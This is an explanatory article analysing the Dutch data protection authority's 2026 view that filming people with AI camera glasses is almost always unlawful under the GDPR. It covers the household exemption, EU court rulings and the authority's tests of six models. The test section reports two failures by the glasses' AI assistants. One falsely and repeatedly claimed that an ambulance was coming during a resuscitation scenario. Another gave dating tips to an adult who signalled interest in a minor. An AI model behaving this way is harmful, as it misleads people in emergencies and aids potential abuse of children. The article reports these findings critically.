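# Why the Dutch Data Protection Authority Says Filming People in Public with AI Camera Glasses Is Almost Always Prohibited

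## What the Dutch authority said and the law it applied

On 22 September 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published its conclusion that filming other people with camera glasses is almost always prohibited. The AP based this on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal information, which the Dutch call the AVG. On 19 November 2026, the AP repeated the conclusion and also advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use.

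AI camera glasses look much like ordinary glasses but have a built-in camera and microphone and connect to an app and an AI assistant. The best known are the Ray-Ban models that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica. Netkwesties' *Kan regelgeving het stiekem opnemen met camerabrillen voorkomen?*, an article on a Dutch site about internet policy, put sales so far at around 5 million pairs and Meta's market share at 80 percent. The AP addressed its warning to the private individuals who wear the glasses. That is somewhat unusual, since most people know the GDPR as a law for companies and public bodies.

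### The authority and its two statements

Every EU country has an independent authority that enforces the GDPR. The Dutch one is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). Its position paper *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025) describes its task as supervising compliance with fundamental rights in the processing of personal data. Since January 2023, the AP has also coordinated the Dutch regulators that deal with algorithms and AI systems, and mapped the risks that span their fields. *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* (van Trigt, 2026) reports that the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible GDPR violations in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before, and that many of them concerned cameras.

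The AP's September statement concerns only data protection, the older of its jobs. Its title is *AP waarschuwt gebruikers camerabrillen dat filmen van anderen vrijwel altijd verboden is*, or "AP warns users of camera glasses that filming others is almost always prohibited". According to Netkwesties' summary, the AP explained that anyone who processes camera images of people needs a valid legal ground and must tell those people what happens to their data. The recording light, a small lamp on the frame meant to show that the camera is on, is not enough. There may be an exception for strictly personal or household use, but it ends once the wearer makes the images public. The AP also singled out hospitals, courts, religious buildings and political party meetings, where a recording can reveal medical, legal, religious or political information that the law protects more strictly. It advised organisations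 with their own buildings, stadiums or grounds to ban the use of camera glasses in their house rules where necessary.

The November press release, *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* ("AP advises against buying AI camera glasses"), covers many more topics than the September page but much less of the law. In the version published by Leudal.nieuws.nl (2026), only one sentence deals with the prohibition. In it, the AP wrote that it had "already warned earlier" that filming bystanders is almost always prohibited, and linked to its September page. Most of the rest concerns the AP's own tests of six models, in which it found risks to wearers as well as to the people around them. Press coverage followed that emphasis. A report by the news agency ANP, published as Nieuws.nl's *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP* (2026), opened with the danger to users.

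The AP's November advice concerns glasses "for general use", and the AP named legitimate applications, such as helping people who are visually impaired or have trouble reading. The advice is also limited to the present. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), an article on anoni.net, describes it as a recommendation not to buy general-purpose models "for now". The statement about filming has neither limit. The AP changed one word in that statement, from "others" (*anderen*) in September to "bystanders" (*omstanders*) in November, but it linked the second phrase to the first page, so it presumably meant the same people. A bystander here is anyone other than the wearer whom the glasses record.

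In both statements, the AP told the public how it interprets the GDPR. Neither is a ruling against a particular wearer or company. The AP cannot add prohibitions to the law by press release, and courts may interpret the law differently, so its conclusion is only as strong as its argument. The November release only refers back to the September text, so that argument has to come from the September text and the GDPR itself.

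### Why the GDPR works as a prohibition with conditions

No article of the GDPR mentions camera glasses, or forbids filming in the street. The prohibition comes out of a handful of general notions.

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name and a recognisable face or voice, even if the person holding the recording doesn't know whose it is, because someone could still single that person out. The AP has previously applied this test to cameras in advertising billboards. It told the advertising industry that European privacy law applies when people are recognisable in the picture, according to Security Management's *Toestemming vereist voor filmen uit billboard*. A spokeswoman explained that a billboard that counts passers-by and registers only their outlines does not process personal data, so its owner needs no consent.

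Under Article 4 of the GDPR, processing covers nearly anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, recording, storing, consulting, using, passing on and erasing it. Making a video counts as processing even if it is never published, and publishing it is a separate act of processing.

The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens, and the controller carries most of the legal duties. A wearer who presses the button to film a street scene has decided both things. (The vendor, the company that sells the glasses or runs their app and AI service, may be a controller too for what it does with the footage.)

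Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful "only if and to the extent that" at least one of six legal bases applies: the consent of the person concerned, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, provided the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh them. The GDPR therefore prohibits processing by default, unlike most everyday law, which allows whatever no rule forbids. Article 5 also requires the controller to show that one of the six bases applies.

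Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller must also tell people, among other things, who is processing their data, for what purpose, on which legal basis and who will receive the data. Meeting this duty does not remove the need for a legal basis.

If the GDPR applies, a wearer who films a street musician for forty seconds while a dozen people walk through the frame becomes the controller for thirteen people's data. The wearer needs a legal basis that holds for each of them, including the twelve passers-by he or she had no interest in filming, and must inform each of them. The musician might nod at the camera, but the passers-by will probably be gone before they notice anything.

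The Dutch coverage repeatedly describes this conditional prohibition with the word *zomaar*, which means roughly "just like that". One may not *zomaar* film people or share the images, meaning one may not do so without first meeting the conditions. English translations tend to omit the word or render it as "simply", which makes the rule look either more absolute or vaguer than it is.

### The argument in steps

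With these notions in place, the reasoning from the GDPR to the AP's conclusion takes five premises:

1. A recognisable image of a person is personal data, and filming that person is processing.
2. The GDPR applies to such processing unless an exemption takes it out of the law's reach.
3. The exemption that matters here, for purely personal or household activity, usually does not cover filming strangers in public.
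4. The wearer therefore needs a legal basis, and usually has none.
5. The wearer must also inform the people in the picture, and usually does not.

It follows that filming strangers with camera glasses is almost always against the GDPR.

The AP did not lay out its reasoning in this form. Some of the premises are its own, and some come from the law. Parts of two premises are reconstructed because the conclusion depends on them and they do not appear in the AP's text, as reported.

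There is little to dispute in the first two. Netkwesties reported the AP's explanation as a restriction on publishing and on recording, which it described as processing personal data. The Luxembourg data protection authority (CNPD) likewise says in *Smart glasses* that the GDPR applies when the glasses film or record identifiable people. It adds that selling or owning them is not prohibited in general. The AP has not claimed otherwise, since its prohibition covers filming and not wearing the glasses with the camera off. The law applies unless an exemption does because Article 2 covers all automated processing of personal data, which includes any digital recording, and then lists exclusions.

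The AP said least about the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c), although the argument depends most on it. Its September text acknowledged that an exception can apply to strictly personal or household use, and said that the exception ends once the images become public. As far as the published accounts show, it did not say that a wearer who films strangers and shows the footage to nobody falls outside the exemption. An older answer on the AP's question page suggests the opposite. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Do I have to comply with privacy laws* (2022) states that a private individual who makes camera recordings for domestic use does not, in principle, come under the GDPR. It adds that the law does apply to someone who films part of the public road for security, or who makes images available to an unlimited number of people. A wearer who films a market for a private holiday album does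 neither. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, from the German law firm Noerr, draws the natural conclusion that the exemption permits "purely private use" of such cameras, at least under data protection law.

This gap matters more because the AP says "almost always". Suppose, for illustration, that the exemption covered three in ten of wearers' recordings of strangers. Then at most seven in ten could be prohibited, however weak the wearers' legal basis or dim their recording lights, and seven in ten is not "almost always". The AP's phrase can be accurate for filming itself only if the exemption covers very little of it.

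The AP said that filming requires a legal basis but did not spell out why wearers usually lack one. Four of the six possible grounds hardly ever fit a private person filming in the street, who has no contract with passers-by, no statutory duty to record them and no public task, and is seldom saving a life. That leaves consent and legitimate interests. Hamburg's data protection authority addressed both in a report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, published shortly before the AP's statement. In the passage that Netkwesties quoted, it concluded that recognisable images of people outside the wearer's circle of close friends and family are not permissible in practically relevant situations, because informed consent cannot be obtained in practice and legitimate interests justify the recording only in rare cases. The AP presumably reasons along similar lines, since its "almost always" would otherwise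 have no support, but it did not set out this reasoning itself.

The duty to inform is the only premise that the AP stated in full. The authority said that people must know what happens to their data, and that the light on the frame is not enough to inform them.

The last two premises are independent. A wearer with no legal basis for filming breaks the law even after telling everyone in sight about the camera. A wearer who has a legal basis, for example because he or she is recording an assault as evidence, may still fail to give the required information, but could in principle fix that by giving it. Anyone arguing that ordinary filming is lawful must therefore refute both premises, unless they can show that the household exemption applies, in which case they need not address either.

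Until it reaches the question of informing people, the argument doesn't depend on the camera being in a pair of glasses, a point that seems to have attracted little comment. A phone also makes recognisable images of strangers, and its owner also needs a legal basis if the GDPR applies. Netkwesties noted in the same article that people photograph strangers with their phones all the time to post on social media, often secretly, and that this is generally allowed, although portrait rights (the right of a person depicted to object to publication) can restrict it. *Smart glasses*, from the Swedish authority IMY, applies the same rules to the glasses as to a phone camera and says that filming in public is usually permitted.

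Sweden and the Netherlands apply the same Regulation. If the AP is right about wearers, it is hard to see why a tourist's phone video of a crowded square should be lawful, unless the household exemption for some reason protects the tourist but not the wearer. The glasses do make filming harder for passers-by to notice. They can see someone raise a phone, even if that doesn't tell them who is filming or why, whereas someone filming with glasses may seem only to glance at them. This supports the AP's worry about secrecy, but it does not by itself take the wearer's footage out of the exemption.

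### Whether the phrase covers filming or only sharing

Press coverage of the September statement could leave readers with quite different ideas of what had become risky. ANP's report, in the version that Nieuws.nl's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026) put online at 6:14 that morning, has filming in the headline but begins with the point that people who film others with camera glasses usually may not just share or publish the images. Further down, according to the text in Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026), the privacy rules apply as soon as someone shares the images or makes them public, and exceptions sometimes apply for personal use. On that account, a wearer who shares nothing would seem to have little to fear. Quell (2026), in *AP says sharing images from Meta glasses is not allowed*, likewise reported for the English-language site DutchNews that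 sharing breaks the GDPR unless everyone in the image gives permission.

Others took the statement to be about the camera itself. *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026), from the current affairs programme EenVandaag, opened with the claim that merely filming in public is not allowed, then turned to what people can do once images of them appear online. Kahan's *The Netherlands Warns of "Perverts' Glasses"* (2026), a Hebrew article published on the Israeli site ynet after the November release, ran under a headline to the effect that filming in public has almost no justification. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) instead applied the phrase "almost always prohibited" to violating bystanders' privacy, which makes it nearly a tautology.

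The AP contributed to the confusion. The sentence Quell quoted from its statement refers to people who "share, publish, or use for other purposes" recognisable images of others. Katja Mur, an AP board member, said that people should be able to walk down the street without fearing that someone films them unnoticed and then shares the images and puts them online. Her example combines filming with sharing, and the harm she described is complete only when the images are shared.

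Even so, the phrase is better read as covering the filming itself. The AP used that verb in its title. Two months later, after media coverage had largely presented the message as one about sharing, it wrote again that filming bystanders is almost always prohibited, and did not narrow the claim. Its complaint about the recording light also supports this reading. A light on the frame can only inform people about a recording in progress, so its inadequacy would be irrelevant if the law applied only to later publication. The AP was also concerned that people in hospitals and courts might be filmed or analysed without noticing, a problem that exists whether or not the video is ever put online.

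The legal definitions also support this reading, because recording alone counts as processing. If the GDPR applies to a wearer's footage, its duties begin when the camera starts recording.

Everything then depends on that "if", and the shorter press versions include a point here that the AP's title omits. If a wearer films strangers on a beach and posts the video on a public account, the AP itself says the household exemption no longer applies, and its reasons then apply in full. If the wearer sends the video to one friend, the reports of the September statement differ. According to ANP, the rules apply once images are "shared or made public", while in Netkwesties' summary they apply only once images are public. The AP's 2022 answer, which refers to an unlimited number of people, fits the narrower version better. If the video stays on the wearer's own phone, the filming is still almost always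 prohibited according to the AP's title, but in the text below it the AP accepts that an exception may apply and does not explain why it usually would not.

The billboard case shows how the AP could have moved from requiring a legal basis to calling filming "almost always" prohibited without noticing a gap. In that case, it said that companies filming passers-by from advertising columns must "almost always" ask for consent. This follows directly from the need for a legal basis, because companies cannot claim the household exemption. A private person wearing camera glasses can at least try to claim it, so "almost always" is a stronger claim when the AP applies it to private people. The AP has not yet published the reasoning needed to support that claim for footage that never leaves the wearer's hands.

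## What the glasses do and what tests of six models found

Whether footage stays with the wearer depends largely on which function of the glasses they use. A holiday video may stay on the wearer's phone, but a question to the AI assistant, which uses the same camera, normally goes to a company's server.

### From the frame to a server and back

Besides the camera and microphone, the frame has a speaker and Bluetooth, according to Poland's data protection authority. It has little room for a battery or processor, so the glasses rely heavily on the wearer's phone. The wearer pairs the glasses with the vendor's app, which handles settings, storage and the internet connection.

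eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* describes how someone takes a photo or video with Meta's glasses. The wearer presses a button or gives a voice command, and the recording light should come on. The file first sits in the memory of the glasses. According to the US digital rights group EFF, it stays there until the wearer imports it onto a phone, but by default this happens automatically, through the Meta AI app that every wearer needs in order to set up the glasses. Livestreaming is an exception, since it sends the images out while the camera is still running.

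Data travels further when the wearer asks the assistant a question. Suppose a wearer in a pharmacy holds up a box of tablets and asks how many she may take per day. The microphones pick up the question and the camera photographs the box. The glasses send both to the phone, and the app sends them over the internet to a server, where an AI model produces an answer. The answer returns by the same route and plays through the speaker in the frame. If the pharmacist and another customer were standing behind the box, images of their faces may well have gone to the server too, although the wearer only asked about the tablets and probably wouldn't call this filming.

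Meta's glasses cannot answer such questions on their own. Particle News' *Meta's Ray-Ban AI glasses under EU scrutiny* summarises technical tests in which Swedish reporters found that the AI functions need an internet connection and run on Meta's servers. eWeek reported that Meta told the BBC contractors may examine images and videos that people share with Meta AI.

It is less clear how much ordinary footage takes this route. In Hart van Nederland's *Consumentenbond wil verbod op camerabril Meta* (2026), Sandra Molenaar, director of the Dutch consumers' association (Consumentenbond), said that all the videos and photos the glasses make go to Meta. Meta says that they stay on the user's devices unless the user shares them with Meta AI. Bot Mutiny's *Dutch Watchdog Advises Against Buying AI Camera Glasses* (2026), which drew on Meta's privacy policy, also reports that uploads depend on the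 function and the settings. A video that the wearer only keeps in Meta's app is not yet on Meta's servers, so Molenaar's statement is probably too broad. The practical difference may still be small, since EFF expects that most smart glasses will lead to photos and videos being online at some point, and few people change default settings.

### How the AP set up its study

The AP's report on its tests, dated 18 November 2026, is called *RAN special: AI-camerabrillen onder de loep* (roughly, "AI camera glasses under the magnifying glass"). RAN is the AP's regular series of reports on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands, so the study is as much a part of the AP's work on AI as of its work on privacy. This helps explain why the AP asked the glasses for first-aid advice.

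In September and October 2026, the AP tested six models available to consumers in the Netherlands. They cost from under €100 to over €500, according to KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses*, which cites a report by the British technology site The Register. The AP tested two of the six at length, in simulated situations where people's safety was at stake. It also examined the glasses' design and documentation, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

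The AP did not name the brands. According to an ANP report published by Hart van Nederland, this was because the study was a *steekproef*, a Dutch word for either a random sample or a spot check. A spokesperson also declined to link any result to a price, and the AP said it wanted to show the risks of AI glasses in general.

The small sample is not an entirely convincing reason to withhold the models' names. It makes conclusions about untested models risky, but it does not prevent the AP from naming the six it tested. The AP may have worried that naming them would make all other models look safe, or that publicising a security flaw before the vendor had fixed it would help attackers. Without the names, buyers cannot tell which models to avoid, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same products.

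A study of six models can show that a fault exists. If a vendor claims that its camera stops recording when someone covers the light, one pair that keeps recording disproves the claim for that model. The same fault in several models is also unlikely to be one vendor's mistake.

Six models are much too few to estimate how common a fault is across the market. The published accounts do not report that the AP chose them at random. Even if it did, and five of the six failed a test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all models that would fail would run from about 36 percent to nearly 100 percent.

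Sales make the problem worse, because a count of models gives a little-known pair as much weight as the market leader. Netkwesties reported a market share of 80 percent for Meta. Suppose, for illustration, that one Meta model was among the six and accounts for all of Meta's sales. With the same AP count of five failures out of six, at least 80 percent of the glasses on the street would pass if that model was the only one to pass, and at least 80 percent would fail if it was among the five that failed.

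The test results also go out of date quickly, because vendors update the software in the glasses and can replace the AI model on the server without the wearer noticing. Faults that the AP found in September may since have been fixed, and glasses that did well may now perform worse.

### Recording lights and covered cameras

*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* recounts the AP's finding that only one of the six pairs had a recording light that stood out from some distance in everyday light. Most of the others used a white light, and some of the lights were too dim or did not blink. The lights were also easy to cover. All but one pair kept recording after the AP covered the light, although the vendors say this should be impossible.

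The published accounts do not make clear whether the model with the noticeable light was also the one that stopped recording when its light was covered. If it was, one of the six models passed both checks. If they were different models, none did, because the wearer could cover the noticeable light and keep filming, and people would probably miss the light on the other model.

The AP withheld the brands, but two other investigations, both of Meta's glasses, make it less likely that cheap, obscure models account for most of the failures. Hamburg's data protection authority found the light on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, regardless of generation, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. The light worked only for people who stood close to the wearer and looked straight at the frame.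 The investigators also showed that the safeguard against covering the light was incomplete.

IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* reports a similar result from the Consumentenbond, which could still record with the light covered after Meta's privacy updates of 2 September. The Consumentenbond also found the light hard to see in bright sun. Meta had announced in July that its glasses would disable the camera if they detected that someone had physically tampered with the light or destroyed it. That may stop a wearer who drills out the light, but the Consumentenbond had recorded without damaging anything.

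The AP's report says that glasses can technically detect a blocked light, so a vendor can do something about this fault. A bystander's attention is harder to engineer. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out that even someone quite close to the wearer may miss a small LED, especially on a sunny day. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, adds that for certain uses there is no light at all. (Whether even a clearly visible light would tell bystanders what the GDPR requires is a separate question.)

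Wearers can also miss a recording, as the user of one pair did during the tests. The published accounts describe only one such case, and an accidental touch or a misheard command could have caused it. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption in the AP's September warning that wearers know when they are filming.

### Servers and security

Every AI function the AP tested processed data on external servers, mostly outside the EU. The AP found that users do not learn which AI models handle their data or which companies receive it. Those companies may use the data to train new models.

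For one pair, the AP compared the data traffic with the documentation. The app's privacy statement named Singapore, but traffic went to a server in China. If someone in a picture asks where it is going, a conscientious wearer who checks the privacy statement will answer "Singapore", which is wrong or at least incomplete. Because the vendor did not disclose the server in China, the wearer could find out about it only by monitoring the app's network traffic, which hardly any consumer knows how to do.

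Tests of this kind show only which server a phone contacts first, and a company can move the data elsewhere afterwards. In the Swedish reporters' tests, phones paired with Meta's glasses contacted servers in Sweden and Denmark, according to Particle News. That is compatible with the AP's finding that the servers were "mostly" outside the EU, but it doesn't prove that the data remained in Scandinavia. A mismatch like the one between Singapore and China is stronger evidence than a match would have been, because a single connection can show that the privacy statement left something out.

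The AP also found serious security problems in several of the glasses. Someone nearby could connect to them without the user's login details, take photos and videos, and retrieve recordings that the wearer had not yet imported to the phone. On these models, a wearer who turns off automatic import to keep videos away from the vendor's app would leave them longer on the glasses, where a stranger could retrieve them.

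The AP demonstrated these weaknesses in tests, and Bot Mutiny rightly warns against reading them as a count of actual attacks. KBY Technologies adds that it is not known how close an attacker would have to be, or whether the vendors have since fixed the faults. Because of the flaw, someone other than the wearer may be looking through the camera. A bystander who asks a friend to take off the glasses or stop recording is therefore relying on the friend being in control of them.

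### Wrong answers when safety was at stake

The results that received the most attention had little to do with bystanders' privacy. In one simulated emergency, a tester asked one pair of glasses how to resuscitate someone. The assistant replied several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had alerted the emergency services. Language models can easily make this mistake because they can produce a plausible sentence about an ambulance even when nobody has called one. A wearer who believed the assistant might not call 112, the European emergency number, and help could arrive too late.

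Another pair gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor. An AP spokesperson told ANP that the tester showed the glasses an AI-generated picture of a young girl and said he wanted a date, and the assistant gave him tips. When he then stressed that the age difference was rather large, the assistant advised him to ask her age. The testers stopped there because they had seen enough. The assistant had missed both the picture and a fairly strong hint, but the test does not show how it would have responded to a more explicit request.

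The AP also reported that the glasses made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets and interpreting extreme weather warnings, and that in another test they did not take into account the safety warnings on toys for young children. The leaflet errors may be the most awkward for the glasses' defenders, because reading small print aloud is one of the most obvious ways the glasses could help people with poor eyesight or low literacy. The AP considers this use legitimate, but these people are also the least able to check the answer against the leaflet. The AP likewise wrote that the technology must be reliable for these users in particular.

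The sample is even smaller here, since the AP tested only two models at length. Its results show that assistants sold to Dutch consumers can give dangerous answers, and the repetition in the ambulance test makes a one-off error unlikely. They do not establish how often a wearer would receive a false ambulance message. Measuring that would require many runs of the same scenario, with different wordings and on more models.

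It is also unclear how many of these problems are specific to glasses. The answers come from an AI model on a server, and a phone app using the same model could make the same mistakes. Glasses may still make those mistakes more harmful. KBY Technologies suggests that a voice in one's ear can feel more authoritative than text on a screen. Someone giving chest compressions also has both hands occupied, which is a good reason to ask the glasses for help but makes the answers hard to check.

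Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, called glasses that film people unnoticed "already worrying" (*al zorgelijk*), but said that wrong advice when someone's life is at stake goes a step too far. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, in *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), quotes the AP as describing the risks as "zeer groot en ingrijpend" (very great and far-reaching). The AP was judging how bad the consequences could be. With six models and no error rates, it had much less evidence of how often they would occur.

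### Why the legal view does not depend on the tests

The AP published its legal view on 22 September, almost two months before the test results. The ANP report from that day, as printed by Dagblad010, mentions no tests of particular models.

The AP's argument would hold even if every model had passed. A wearer who films a crowded tram records recognisable faces and, if the GDPR applies, needs a legal basis for each one, even if the glasses have a bright light that nobody can cover, secure software, servers in the EU and an assistant that never misreads a leaflet. The AP's September objection to the recording light applies to a good light as well as a dim one. The tests gave the AP an additional, more practical objection, which is that many bystanders will not see the light.

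The worst results, such as a false message about an ambulance, are good reasons not to buy the glasses, but they have no bearing on whether the owner may film a stranger. The finding about servers is relevant to that question because it concerns where the pictures go. A wearer who asks the assistant about a street scene may have sent pictures of passers-by to a company without publishing them or showing them to anyone.

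## When filming for private purposes falls outside the GDPR

When a private person films with camera glasses, whether the GDPR applies usually depends on the household exemption. If the exemption covers a clip, the wearer has no GDPR duties towards the people in it, though other laws still apply, including the criminal law on secret filming. Most of the disagreement among European authorities about camera glasses comes from differing views on how far the exemption reaches.

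### The text of the exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply when a natural person processes personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A natural person is a human being, not a company or public body. The article contains no examples and no conditions about where the activity takes place, who appears in the data or what device the person uses.

According to recital 18 of the GDPR, a personal or household activity has "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The examples in recital 18 are correspondence, keeping addresses, and "social networking and online activity undertaken within the context of such activities". Under the same recital, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide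 the means for such private processing, so a vendor cannot rely on the wearer's exemption.

The word "purely" could refer only to the purpose, which would exempt any recording made for private reasons, or to the private sphere as a whole, in which case the people and places in the recording also matter. A holiday video of a market would be exempt under the first reading but may not be under the second.

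The examples in the recital only partly clarify the exemption's scope. An address book contains other people's data, possibly without their knowledge, so the exemption cannot be limited to data about one's own household. But people usually keep the addresses of people they know, and none of the examples involves collecting data about strangers in the street.

### Two judgments on publishing online

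The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on how to interpret the exemption. Its three best-known judgments on it all concern the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which contained the exemption in the same words. Two of the judgments are about publication.

In Lindqvist (C-101/01, 2003), the Court considered the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish woman who taught religion as a catechist alongside her regular job. In 1998, she made web pages on her home computer for parishioners preparing for confirmation. The pages gave the names, jobs and hobbies of Lindqvist and 18 colleagues, and in some cases their telephone numbers. They also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half time. Lindqvist had not asked her colleagues first, and she removed the pages when she heard that some objected. A Swedish court fined her 4,000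 kronor.

The Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only activities in the course of people's private or family life. Lindqvist had made her pages at home and earned nothing from them, but the Court found that putting personal data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can see them, was clearly not such an activity.

Buivids (C-345/17, 2019) is closer to filming with camera glasses. Sergejs Buivids filmed officers in a Latvian police station while he was giving a statement in a case against him, and posted the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to draw attention to what he considered unlawful police conduct. The Latvian data protection authority objected that he had not told the officers why he was filming them, and asked him to take the video down.

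The Court held that the exemption did not apply, because Buivids had put the video on a website without restricting who could watch it. The officers were on duty, but their data were still protected. The Court left the Latvian courts to decide whether Buivids could rely on the separate exception for journalism.

Buivids filmed once, by hand and for his own reasons, which is closer to how someone might use camera glasses than to how a security camera works. But the Court ruled that his video was not exempt because he had published it without restricting who could see it. It did not have to decide whether the video would have been exempt if he had kept it on his camera.

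### A camera on a family home

The Ryneš judgment (C-212/13, 2014) comes closest to answering that question. For several years, unknown people had attacked the Czech home of František Ryneš and his family and broken its windows. He installed a fixed camera under the eaves that filmed the entrance to his house, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. It stored images without sound on a hard disk and recorded over the old ones when the disk was full. The system had no monitor, and only Ryneš had access to the recordings.

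In October 2007, someone broke a window with a catapult. Ryneš gave the footage to the police, who used it to identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was lawful, and the Czech data protection authority found that Ryneš had recorded people in the street without informing them or getting their consent.

The Court agreed that data protection law applied to him. His camera covered a public space, even if only partly, so it was "directed outwards from the private setting of the person processing the data" and fell outside the exemption. The Court added that the authorities could take into account his interest in protecting his property, health and family, so the recording was not necessarily illegal.

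The exemption did not cover Ryneš's images, even though he had not published them and had kept them to himself until he had a crime to report. Keeping a recording private is therefore not always enough to exempt a wearer from the GDPR.

### Whether Ryneš applies to a moving camera

Noerr makes the most developed case against applying Ryneš to glasses. The firm points out that the judgment concerned fixed, continuous and indiscriminate surveillance of a defined area, whereas people use wearable cameras on the move, occasionally and socially. In its view, academics and authorities have turned a ruling about a security camera into a general rule that nothing filmed in public can be exempt. It also argues that Article 2(2)(c) depends on the private purpose of the processing, not the place of recording, so a wearer who films a holiday memory has the same purpose as someone who photographs it with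 a phone.

The point about surveillance is somewhat persuasive. The Court ruled on video surveillance "such as that at issue", and in its formal answer it referred to continuous recording, a family home and the aim of protecting it. A one-minute clip of a market has none of these features.

The point about purpose is much weaker. Ryneš wanted to stop people from breaking his family's windows, which is a clearly personal reason for owning a camera. If a private purpose were enough, he should have won. Noerr comes close to conceding this when it asks whether courts should still use pre-GDPR case law as the benchmark.

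The Court has also applied its reasoning in a case without cameras, Jehovan todistajat (C-25/17, 2018), which Noerr does not discuss. Members of the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland went door to door and took notes about the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The Court held that an activity is not purely personal if it extends, even partly, to a public space and is therefore directed outwards from the private setting of the person processing the data. This makes it harder to treat the test as a special rule for cameras mounted on houses.

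Taken literally, however, the formula would cover almost every photograph taken outdoors. A father who films his daughter on a crowded beach also records strangers in a public space. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, does not read the law that way. Its 2020 guidelines on video devices give the example of a tourist who records a holiday with a phone and a camcorder and shows the footage to friends and family. Such footage usually includes strangers, but the EDPB considered it exempt as long as the tourist does not make it accessible to an indefinite number of people.

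The exemption for private purposes can cover a tourist's holiday video but not Ryneš's camera if the test is the role strangers play in the recording. Ryneš installed his camera to record whoever came near the house, so that he could identify them if necessary. The Witnesses' notes were likewise about the people they visited. Strangers appear in a holiday video because they happened to be walking past the cathedral. The Court has never stated the test in these words, but it fits the results better than a test based on the place or purpose of the recording alone.

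Noerr reaches similar results with a different argument, proposing that social acceptance should count in the assessment. It considers private videos of graduation ceremonies, school performances and sporting events exempt if nobody publishes them, but does not consider targeted recordings of individuals, voyeuristic recordings or indiscriminate filming acceptable with any device. On this view, a man who secretly films one particular woman on a tram could not rely on the exemption, even if he never showed the video to anyone. Social acceptance is a weak basis for that conclusion, though, because the GDPR does not mention it, as Noerr acknowledges, and surveys suggest that many people have not accepted camera glasses. UODO's *Inteligentne okulary* (2026) ("Smart glasses"), a guide from the Polish data protection authority, cites a French survey of 2,128 adults in which 67 percent considered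 the glasses a threat to privacy.

Some uses of the glasses are much closer to Ryneš than to the tourist. Someone who leaves the camera running on the way to work every morning films each passer-by incidentally, but records the same neighbours and shopkeepers day after day. *Spioneren met hobbydrones en andere technologieën door burgers* (Galič, Noorman and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Dutch justice ministry on how citizens spy on one another, explains that one recording may reveal little, but dozens or hundreds of harmless pieces of information together can give a telling picture of someone's private life. Glasses that record the same street every day therefore do much the same thing as a camera fixed under the eaves of a house.

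Mobility does not necessarily make a camera less intrusive, either. Nobody can keep track of all the camera glasses in a city the way people in Ryneš's street could learn where his camera was. The French authority CNIL warns of a shift from fixed, regulated surveillance to mobile surveillance that is almost invisible. UODO similarly says that phones film only what their owners point them at, whereas glasses film everything the wearer sees. That description fits a camera that runs all day, but it fits less well when a wearer presses a button and records a market for one minute.

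Noerr answers the concern about secrecy by pointing out that bystanders cannot always tell whether someone with a phone is reading or filming, but they can tell considerably more often with a phone than with camera glasses. The relevance of secrecy to the exemption is less clear, since Article 2(2)(c) does not require other people to notice the activity. A visible camera would not, on its own, make Ryneš's recordings exempt. Secrecy may still show that a wearer is targeting someone, and it certainly matters once the GDPR applies.

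Ryneš probably extends to some moving cameras, particularly those that record for long periods or are aimed at strangers. Extending it to every short private clip would require reading the judgment more literally than the EDPB does, and the Court has not yet ruled on such a clip.

### What the AP has told private individuals

In its earlier answers to the public, the AP stayed close to the facts of Ryneš. Its 2022 answer applied the GDPR to filming in public space and gave the example of a garden security camera that also covers the adjacent road. The AP's separate rule on publication follows Lindqvist.

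According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *My neighbor's camera films me walking down my street. Is that allowed?* (2025), a neighbour may in principle film only their own house and garden. The AP allows the camera to cover part of the road if there is no other way, for example because the front door opens directly onto it or the neighbour wants to watch a bicycle parked near the house. The neighbour must then limit the intrusion, for instance by zooming in as far as possible.

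Neither answer covers someone who films a street for pleasure. The AP did discuss moving cameras, including dashcams and drones, in its policy rules on camera surveillance (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2016), which predate the GDPR. But it wrote those rules mainly for organisations, which cannot claim the household exemption.

In September 2026, the AP said that the exception for personal use of camera glasses ends on publication. This suggests that a wearer may film something lawfully and lose the protection later, because the exception can only end if it first applied. The English wording that Quell quoted supports this reading. If wearers may not simply share images, publish them or use them "for other purposes", there must be some permitted use, most obviously private viewing.

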